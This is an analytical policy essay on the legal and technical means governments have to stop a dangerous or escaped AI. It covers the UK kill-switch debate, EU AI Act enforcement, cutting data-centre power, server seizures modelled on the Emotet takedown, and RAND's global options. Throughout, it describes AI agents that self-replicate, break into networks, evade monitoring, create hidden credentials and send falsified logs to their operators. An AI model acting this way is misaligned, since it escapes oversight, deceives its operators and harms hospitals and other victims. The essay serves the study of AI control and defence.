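Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*.

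The British government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI because people could still develop or misuse a model elsewhere after Britain had blocked it, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, agreed that a British switch would do little, saying Britons would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

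This is a good argument about a superintelligence that an American company is building in America, but it is much weaker for some of the other dangers the amendment was meant to cover.

| Where the danger is | What a British order could do |
|---|---|
| A foreign developer is building a dangerous model | Almost nothing |
| Agents on foreign servers attack British networks | Very little, since the attackers aren't British users |
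| An agent working inside a British hospital misbehaves | Cut it off from the hospital, wherever the model runs |
| A dangerous model runs in British data centres | Stop those copies, at some cost to other customers |
| Copies are running in Britain and several allied countries | Help a lot if the allies act at the same time |

If a rogue AI can copy itself, the effect of a shutdown depends largely on how many copies survive. Suppose that 200 copies are attacking hospitals around the world and that 30 of them run in Britain. Shutting down the British copies would reduce the attacks by 15%. But if the number of copies can double every 54 minutes, roughly the pace in the test by Air and colleagues, the other 170 would grow back to 200 in about 13 minutes. If allies stopped another 150 at the same time, the remaining 20 would need about three hours to reach 200. The numbers of copies are invented,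 and well-defended computers would slow the spread. Even so, joint action would probably give governments time to find the remaining copies, while a British order alone would give them almost none.

An order can also have effects outside the jurisdiction that issued it. Cruise stopped its cars in other states after California's suspension, and the American order against Fable 5 took the model away from British users too. Britain has less of this influence because foreign companies own the leading models. However, Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London, so a British court could at least have jurisdiction over many of the people in charge.

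The peers who wanted the power called it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Clement-Jones had told the Lords that the state needed a legal way to stop an autonomous model in an emergency if it began to threaten critical infrastructure. This is a fair reply to the Cabinet Office, since the power would be worth having even if it worked only in some cases.

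This argument is less convincing as a reply to the point that the bill already covers some of these cases. If a hospital's AI agent misbehaves, an order to the hospital may be enough. The amendment would have added a power over data centres that host a model for other people, and it would have made operators practise for an emergency. Losing the drills may matter more than losing the power, because a legal power is of little use in an emergency if nobody knows how to carry out the order.

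*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign suppliers. Dependence on foreign technology makes any shutdown more disruptive, so a country with its own alternatives could switch off a dangerous model more readily. Building those alternatives would take years.

### What Britain did instead

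A month after the refusal, the AI minister told Parliament about other measures, which he described as "first steps" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that AISI was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of work with developers and the US government to keep its access to models before release. Ministers may have worried that a shutdown power would put this access at risk, but that is a guess.

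Some of the measures would help protect computers, such as those in hospitals, from a dangerous model whether it was running in a British data centre or a foreign one. In two pilot programmes, government departments used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in their software, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work.

On 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules and consultation will come later. Smith (2026) is more alarmed in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. By her reading, a developer anywhere in the world could come under the bill if a British energy company or data centre used its model. The government could then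 inspect the developer, require tests and punish a refusal.

If Smith is right, the government found a partial answer to its own objection within six weeks. It can't stop an American company from building a model, but it can set conditions for selling that model to British essential services. The risk is that developers will withhold their models from Britain. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

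### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the same kind of leverage over a much larger market. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could only enforce them from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

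| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed | The documents aren't enough, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
| 93 | Tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
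| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, deliberately or through negligence |

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on developers to report their own problems.

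Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. For a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But the Commission cannot shut the model down itself, and Article 101 sets no daily penalty for a developer that continues to refuse. The withdrawal would also cover only the European market, so a copy in a Swedish data centre that served only American customers could arguably keep running.

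### How fast the Commission could act

The Act sets few deadlines for the Commission. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules, so they normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Apart from the 10 working days, the times below are guesses.

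| Stage | Urgent case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Get information | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| Evaluate the model | 5 days | 8 weeks |
| Hear the developer | Afterwards | 2 weeks |
| Reach a decision | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| Developer complies | 1 day | 1 week |
| Total | 10 days | 17 weeks |

The Commission could perhaps cut the urgent case from ten days to five by skipping the evaluation. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but doesn't clearly require one before a withdrawal. A court might still ask why the Commission had not tested the model first. Ten days is close to the six California took to ban Waymo from freeways, but much longer than the day or so Washington needed for Fable 5.

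A cooperative developer could speed up the process. Article 93 also lets the Commission accept a developer's promises and make them binding. This would be similar to how Anthropic settled its dispute with Washington, but with a clearer legal basis.

### The break-ins and the research exemption

The Commission has moved at roughly the ordinary pace. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission's powers took effect 12 days later. By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

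Four months is far too long for stopping an attack, but both companies had already ended the tests in question. The investigations matter more for the next incident, particularly if they establish what a developer has to report and how soon. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code the Commission published in 2025 sets a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Google learned of Gemini's intrusions in late July. If they counted as serious, its deadline would have passed by early August, well before it told the public. A private report to the AI Office would have met it, however.

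The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Read literally, this covers the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face and the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

One reply is that, under the same paragraph, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended a trial on Hugging Face, so the lawyers may well win that point.

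They would have more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was already available to a few vetted partners. It might matter whether any of those partners were in Europe. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This requirement would make little sense if the law covered nothing a developer did in its own laboratory. The exemption therefore seems unlikely to block questions about how OpenAI and Anthropic test models they sell in Europe.

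The exemption is a stronger defence for a model that a company never sells. Even losing in court might have little effect on the company, because the Commission's most drastic power is to take a model off the market, and a research model isn't on the market.

Timing could also make a fine harder to impose, because every break-in with a public date happened before the penalties came into force on 2 August 2026. The developers already had duties by then, but a court may be reluctant to let the Commission punish a breach that ended before the Commission could impose penalties. A breach that continued after that date would be easier to penalise.

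### What other countries have promised

A dangerous model's developer may be in one country, its servers in a second and its victims in a third. No government can deal with all three alone, and the newest international statements do little to divide the work among governments.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

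If OpenAI found another group of agents attacking a company, the Paris Call would give it a reason to warn the other signatories. An early warning could help them check their own networks and trace copies. But the Call doesn't require anyone to stop a model and sets no deadline for warnings, and Google has made no promise under it.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His request doesn't bind any country, and even if all countries meet his one-year timetable, there will be no framework until late 2027.

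Countries that agreed to stop a model together would also need to know that the others had stopped it. Narayan told Parliament that Britain would explore how its hardware expertise could help verify claims about the development and operation of AI systems. Such help may be more useful to other countries than a British off switch, but so far Britain only plans to explore the idea.

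## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Most of the powers described so far involve ordering a company to stop its own model. People often suggest cutting off the electricity if the company refuses or no longer controls the model. In September 2026, Axios quoted President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them", apparently meaning dangerous AI systems.

Colgan and colleagues are much less confident, at least about electricity. In a paper published through Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October, they conclude that if the US government had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

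The words "within the law" matter because a utility's engineers can open a circuit breaker in minutes, and in an emergency that threatened the whole country, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues accept this, and concentrate on a moderately capable system that is running on identifiable machines and that its developer can't switch off. Such a system is dangerous enough for people to want its power cut, but perhaps not dangerous enough for a utility to risk breaking the law to do it.

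### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
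| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily, or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems |
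| 5 | Force others to cut the network connections | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection is a way out. The legal powers are untested or poorly suited |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

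They already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs, because agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring and did use credentials their operators didn't know about. But in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the organisation running the test could still end it, so nobody needed the utility to cut the power.

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways people could be left with only the last option. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the AI is operating autonomously. It may be compromised, with its own credentials and monitoring used against it. Or people may fail to agree in time that the AI is out of control.

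An unwilling developer is the easiest of these to deal with, because it can still obey an order. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 on a Friday afternoon but withdrew it that evening. Disagreement is harder to solve by cutting the power. A government might be convinced when the developer isn't, but officials who can't agree to pause one model are unlikely to find it easier to agree to cut a data centre's power.

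### An agent in rented space

In the paper's scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and turns it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders do.

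The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it falsified logs. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't stop it because it has created more under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the agent down because the developer's licence covers only what the firm may build and sell, and the developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines running it.

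The data centre's operator could probably cut power to one tenant's machines within minutes, but it would be acting against a paying customer whose records look legitimate, perhaps at the request of a victim it had never heard of. A cautious operator might want a court order first. Officials could instead try to cut the building's network connections, but they would have to reach every carrier that serves it. If they missed one, the agent could continue operating. The utility could then cut the building's power without the operator's help, but this would black out every other tenant.

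The firm's behaviour is the least convincing part of the scenario, because the firm could presumably stop the agent as soon as it believed the victims. Once several hospitals had traced their attacks to the same firm, a sensible manager would not trust clean logs for long. However, the firm might fear admitting liability, and some delay is plausible. In June, OpenAI staff saw agents scanning the company's research network and let the test continue.

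The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves a gap in this scenario. DHS could order the developer to shut the system down, but the developer would be unable to do it. The firm could, but the Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, and a mid-sized firm probably didn't earn that much. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

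### Finding the machines

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved.

A utility knows how much electricity a building uses and who pays the bill, but not what each tenant's computers are doing. Suppose the agent in the scenario runs on ten servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, in a building that uses 20 megawatts. These figures are invented, though 10 kilowatts is realistic for a server with eight high-end AI chips. The ten servers would use 0.5% of the building's electricity. The utility could not pick them out from the meter readings, and would have to cut power to the whole building to shut them down.

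Someone else would therefore have to trace the agent to the building before the utility could help. By then, the investigators would probably know which tenant was responsible, and the operator could switch off only that tenant's servers. Cutting the building's grid supply is useful mainly when the operator can't or won't do this.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

Cutting the grid connection would not stop the servers immediately. Batteries normally take over at once and last several minutes. Diesel generators usually start within about a minute, and a switch then transfers the building to them. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or two and arrange deliveries for longer outages. The change to backup power is automatic, whether a storm or a government order caused the outage.

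Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025. C3 Newsmag's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* gives the 2024 figure as 60 and attributes the disconnection to a standard safety mechanism that protects computers from unstable voltage.

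The largest event came on 22 July 2026. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told a committee of the grid operator PJM that a transmission line fault at 7:56 a.m. caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power.

Their own protective equipment apparently disconnected these data centres from the grid, and no utility was trying to shut them down. The events are good evidence that many sites can lose grid power at the same moment and keep running, but they provide little evidence about how long a site could keep running if authorities wanted it off.

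They also suggest that the grid could survive a deliberate disconnection. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago in July. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. Disconnecting a single 100-megawatt site would remove less than 3% of the demand lost in July. Cutting off every data centre in northern Virginia at once would be much riskier, so operators would probably want to do it in stages.

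A data centre running on diesel generators will eventually run out of fuel unless more is delivered. The generators burn very roughly 270 litres per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need a 30,000-litre tanker about every 67 minutes, and a 20-megawatt building would need one every five or six hours. Blocking the tankers could therefore stop either site within a day or two, depending on how full its tanks were.

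If the agent still has a network connection, it could make more than 50 copies of itself in two days at the 54-minute pace from the test by Air and colleagues, though conditions in that test were unusually easy. Cutting the network connections first would make the two-day delay much less dangerous. Police who could block the fuel tankers at the gate could probably also go in and turn off the generators.

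Some AI sites generate much of their own electricity and don't need tankers. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the expansion of Elon Musk's AI company. *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, by the American environmental group NRDC, reports plans for an on-site power plant at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. To stop a site that runs on piped gas, officials would also have to shut off the gas, which would probably involve another company and another set of rules.

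### Who can order a utility to disconnect a customer

Utilities regularly disconnect customers, mostly for unpaid bills and after a notice period set by state rules. They can usually disconnect a customer immediately if the wiring is dangerous or firefighters ask them to. But these rules are about debts and physical hazards. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains the Brown paper's objection that the law doesn't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site and wasn't written for computers that could harm people thousands of miles away.

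| Who | What they can do | The difficulty with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Cut off customers who don't pay or whose equipment is dangerous | The site may be electrically safe and its bills up to date |
| State utility commission | Regulate the utility and issue orders to it | It normally gives notice and holds a hearing first |
| Energy Secretary | Order the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency | Congress wrote this power mainly for shortages |
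| Energy Secretary, once the president has declared a grid security emergency | Order measures to protect the grid | An AI that attacks hospitals but not the grid may not qualify |
| Court | Order the data-centre operator, and perhaps the utility, to act | The government needs a legal claim, evidence and time |

The Energy Secretary's general emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is the closest to what officials would need, and the government has used it on data centres several times in 2026. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) records that PJM asked on 26 January for an order to have certain customers run their backup generators, and that it was writing to data-centre owners about the order three days later. A Fallout Files blog post, *grid operator declares energy emergency*, describes another PJM request, for permission to disconnect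 data centres and force them onto their diesel generators.

In early July, PJM had approval to curtail data centres and other large customers "as a last resort" during a heatwave (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). The Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* describes diesel generators running in Ashburn that weekend.

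The Energy Secretary can give a grid operator permission to take data centres off the grid within days. But the purpose is to save electricity for other customers, and the data centres keep computing on their generators. The same kind of order, used against a rogue AI, would take it off the grid without stopping it. Government policy also encourages data centres to be able to run on backup power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* cites a recommendation in President Trump's AI plan to use existing backup power to support the grid when demand peaks.

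Section 202(c) also covers emergencies due to "other causes" besides shortages, and an official might argue that a rogue AI is such a cause. The argument would be strained, because the section is about connecting, generating and delivering electricity, while the official would want to withhold it from one customer over what its computers were doing.

But the Commerce Department arguably stretched export law just as far in June, and Anthropic obeyed in less than five hours. A utility that received an urgent letter from the Energy Secretary might well cut the power first and argue about the law later. The Brown paper's conclusion is therefore more convincing as a description of the law than as a prediction of what officials and utilities would do.

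### Why the courts come before the grid

If private firms won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". This ranking makes sense even though courts are slow, because a judge can order the data centre's operator to act, and the operator controls the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. The operator can also switch off one tenant's machines and leave the others running, which the utility usually can't.

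American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side. But the government would first have to show that particular machines were causing the harm, and in the Brown scenario the firm could produce logs that appeared to prove the opposite. Colgan and colleagues expect going to court to take time, and Heatmap News notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. If the operator had lost control of its own building systems, even a quick order would not be enough, because someone would have to go to the data centre in person.

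A court might also hear from officials who wanted the site to stay on. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, arguing that the company's Grok model "supports mission-critical operations" (Morales, 2026, *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*). Officials who believed Grok was out of control would presumably argue differently, but a department that relied on the model might still ask the court to keep the power on for a few more days.

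Conflicts between shutting down a dangerous AI and keeping essential services running will probably become more common. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to how American critical infrastructure works, and that it is being adopted faster than safeguards are put in place. If a suspected rogue agent shared a building with a water company's control software, a judge would want better evidence before cutting the power than if the shutdown affected only a chatbot.

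### The case for electricity as a point of control

Cutting the electricity is more likely to work against the largest AI sites. Although someone can copy a model's weights in hours, moving hundreds of megawatts of chips, cooling equipment and transformers takes far longer, and few places can supply that much power. Building there generally requires planning permission, generator permits and, in most cases, a grid connection, so officials know where these sites are and can refuse them things they need.

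Towns or counties in at least fourteen states have already paused data-centre development, according to a count McKibben quotes in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*. NRDC cites a report that found at least 75 projects facing community resistance in the first quarter of 2026. Much of this opposition is about matters such as pollution, but a community that can refuse a data centre can also set conditions for approving it.

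One useful condition would be that the operator have a switch that disconnects the batteries and generators along with the grid, and test it every year. The operator could also be required to keep a current list of tenants and an emergency contact who answers at night. These conditions would deal with much of what the Brown paper says is missing, and the rejected British amendment included something similar. Treating customers differently according to what their computers do has some precedent, since the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has separate rules for cryptocurrency mining. A master switch would be an attractive target for hackers, though, so operators might reasonably insist that it only work by hand.

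American regulators are already writing technical rules for large computing sites, to keep the grid reliable. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that the grid operator PJM and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would make data centres stay connected during brief disturbances. Such rules would make an accidental mass disconnection less likely but would not help anyone carry out a deliberate one. Regulators could add a shutdown test, but it isn't clear that anyone has asked them to.

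Even a large data centre can have generators that officials don't know about. Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*, reported that the state fined a site that powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant $1 million after a drone exposed 62 secretly installed gas generators. An emergency plan that listed only the permitted generators would have missed all 62. In Virginia, data centre operators don't have to tell the state's environmental agency when they run their backup generators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. After cutting a site's grid connection, an official might have to send someone to check whether its generators were running.

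Conditions on the largest sites would also not cover the rented servers in the Brown scenario. A state could extend the conditions to ordinary colocation buildings, but there are many more of these, and most will never house a dangerous agent. The cost of a yearly test and a phone number would be easier to justify than the cost of new equipment.

Colgan and colleagues qualify their whole analysis by saying that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think some agents can already move rapidly to almost any device. That seems too strong for today's largest models, though it may be true of smaller ones. A power cut would work best against a large model that cannot run anywhere else, but its weights would still be on the disks when the electricity came back.

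## Seizing servers and stopping copies that have spread

Authorities who want something more lasting than a power cut could seize the machines or take control of them, as police have often done with criminals' servers. One of the best-documented cases is the takeover of Emotet in January 2021.

### How police took over Emotet

Emotet was malicious software that spread through email attachments. Each infected computer joined a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge. The gang behind Emotet sold access to these machines to other criminals, who stole bank details or locked files for ransom. According to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet appears to have infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

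Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists authorities from eight countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that they prepared for more than two years. The German investigation began in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), and the Dutch one in July 2019.

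Two Dutch police officers described the operation to the technology magazine Computable. By April 2020, the police and outside security specialists understood Emotet's network of several hundred servers well. But the most important servers were in Russia, and Dutch police could only watch the traffic. In September, the criminals moved two of their three main servers to the Netherlands. A Dutch law in force since 2019 lets police break into computers on Dutch territory when they investigate serious crimes, so they could now enter both servers. They did so at night, when the criminals were less active.

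Switching off Emotet's servers would have left the infected computers waiting for new instructions. Emotet regularly fetched updates from its main servers, so Dutch and German police prepared their own update, which disconnected each infected computer from the gang and connected it to a police server. All the countries had to act simultaneously to stop the gang from rebuilding, according to *International police operation LadyBird* (2021), a statement by the Dutch prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie. Investigators also found backups that could have let the gang resume operating fairly quickly.

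The FBI had tracked Emotet since 2017 but couldn't reach its servers alone. CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops' hacking in Emotet disruption* calls the Dutch move decisive. In a search warrant affidavit, the FBI described its own part and noted that foreign officers had placed the police file on servers in their own jurisdiction. The FBI also warned more than 20 American hosting companies, and authorities in over 50 countries, about addresses the gang had compromised.

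The police had detected Emotet and mapped most of its network about five months before they could legally enter its main servers. They might have waited much longer if the criminals had left those servers in Russia.

### The clean-up and the return

The January update disabled Emotet without removing it. Germany's federal police, the BKA, waited until 25 April to uninstall it, to collect evidence and give owners time to clean their computers. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA counted more than 50,000 systems connected to the police servers, while WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the number of remaining infections at roughly one million. The clean-up did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet. It was also unclear whether the clean-up covered computers in the United States, and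 some security experts were uneasy about police running code on other people's computers.

Emotet was back on 15 November, less than ten months after the takeover (Duncan, 2021, *Emotet Returns*). Computers already infected with another botnet, TrickBot, downloaded a new version of Emotet, according to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*.

In October 2020, Microsoft obtained an American court order to cut off TrickBot's servers, partly by arguing that TrickBot's operators had infringed Microsoft's copyright. Immunity's *Emotet Malware Is Back* dates TrickBot's reappearance to July 2021, nine months later, though it may never have stopped completely. By those dates, the much more thorough takeover of Emotet kept Emotet offline for only slightly longer. But the takeover did more lasting damage, because Emotet's operators had to rebuild their botnet from scratch and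 needed TrickBot's infrastructure to do it.

Police had made no arrests when the Dutch officers spoke to Computable, so the people who knew how to rebuild Emotet were still free. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who linked Emotet's return to the operators of Conti, a ransomware gang. TrickBot was still a target in May 2024, when seven countries took part in Operation Endgame, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024). Investigators seized more than 100 servers (heise online's *Operation Endgame*). In a later round of the operation, all 20 people wanted by the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, were in Russia, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*.

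Both botnets recovered because something outside the seized machines could restart them. A rogue AI might recover from a single surviving copy, since that copy could do the work of both the malware and the gang.

### What carries over to an AI system

If an AI agent broke into hospital computer systems, police could investigate it as an ordinary computer crime, even without a human suspect. They could probably seek a warrant for the agent's servers without a special AI law, though they would need foreign partners for servers abroad. In the Brown University scenario, where an agent runs on rented servers and sends its owner falsified logs, a warrant would let police act even if the owner refused to believe the victims.

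Emotet could run unnoticed on an office computer, but today's largest AI models need servers full of expensive chips, so there are fewer places to search. Police took more than 100 servers in Operation Endgame, so they could manage to seize ten of these. But a 100-megawatt data centre could hold up to 10,000 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, ignoring the power for cooling. Police would have to seal the building or put someone else in charge of it, and they would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the rogue AI.

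Police were able to disable the Emotet malware on a million computers because those computers accepted updates from a few main servers. An AI copy with a complete set of weights can run without a central server, so police might have to find every copy separately. Cutting off a shared channel could still make the copies less effective. In the scenario *AI 2027*, locking Agent-4's shared memory stops its copies from coordinating their story, though they keep running.

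An AI might also respond faster than Emotet's operators. Dutch prosecutors said the operators adapted quickly to changing circumstances, but the police could wait until they were less active, and an AI doesn't need to sleep. The police also watched Emotet for months, and had to choose between learning more about the gang and warning companies before ransomware hit them. They chose to warn companies as soon as possible, through confidential channels. Watching a system that copies itself would be much riskier, because it could spread to new machines faster than the police could find them.

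Finally, no legitimate business depended on Emotet, and the owners of infected computers had good reason to want it removed. A commercial AI, by contrast, has customers who might go to court to keep it running.

Some governments are strengthening the powers that police would need. A German government bill before the Bundestag in 2026 would give clear authority to fend off cyberattacks to the federal criminal police (BKA) and the federal border police, who now rely mainly on powers for investigating crimes. It would also require digital service providers to pass on to affected customers any official warnings about specific dangers. Both measures could help against an AI agent that was breaking into computers, though neither is specifically about AI.

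### RAND's three worldwide options

If copies had spread too widely for police to find them one by one, governments might consider measures that affect every computer in a region or even the world. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, leaving out power cuts and other local measures. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread worldwide, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. In 2024, METR described a similar danger, in which AI agents copy themselves onto computers around the world.

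The first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space, and the pulses would damage some electronics on the ground by inducing high voltages in them. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 detonations.

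The pulses could wreck electricity grids and telecommunications, which would do enormous harm to people. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Yet the AI's computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding can reduce the field inside it tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off. The attack would make sense only if it weakened the AI more than it weakened people's ability to fight back, and Vermeer doubts that this and his other conditions would all hold.

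The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Governments could disrupt the systems that route traffic or look up addresses, or disconnect the cables and exchanges that carry the traffic. Many essential services depend on the internet, including banking, emergency response and power plant controls, so a long shutdown could do a lot of harm.

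The internet has no central off switch. To stop traffic from being routed, the United States would need to control many network companies based abroad. It might have more success with the system that looks up internet addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American and the other three are in allied countries. But many lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI might not need the system, which exists mainly for human convenience. Cutting physical connections would be more reliable. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over satellites and private links.

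Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise this without the internet.

The third option is to use specialised software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete copies of it. This is the most targeted of the three options, but the software could damage or take over computers that the rogue AI had never reached. People might also lose control of the software and then face a second rogue AI.

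Vermeer thinks software that hunts the rogue AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. The restrictions that keep the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

The police update against Emotet was a very limited version of this idea. It worked because it did one fixed thing and arrived through a channel the criminals had built for their own updates. A hunter would have to find its own way into each machine and make decisions once there, so the Emotet operation gives little reason to expect a hunter to succeed.

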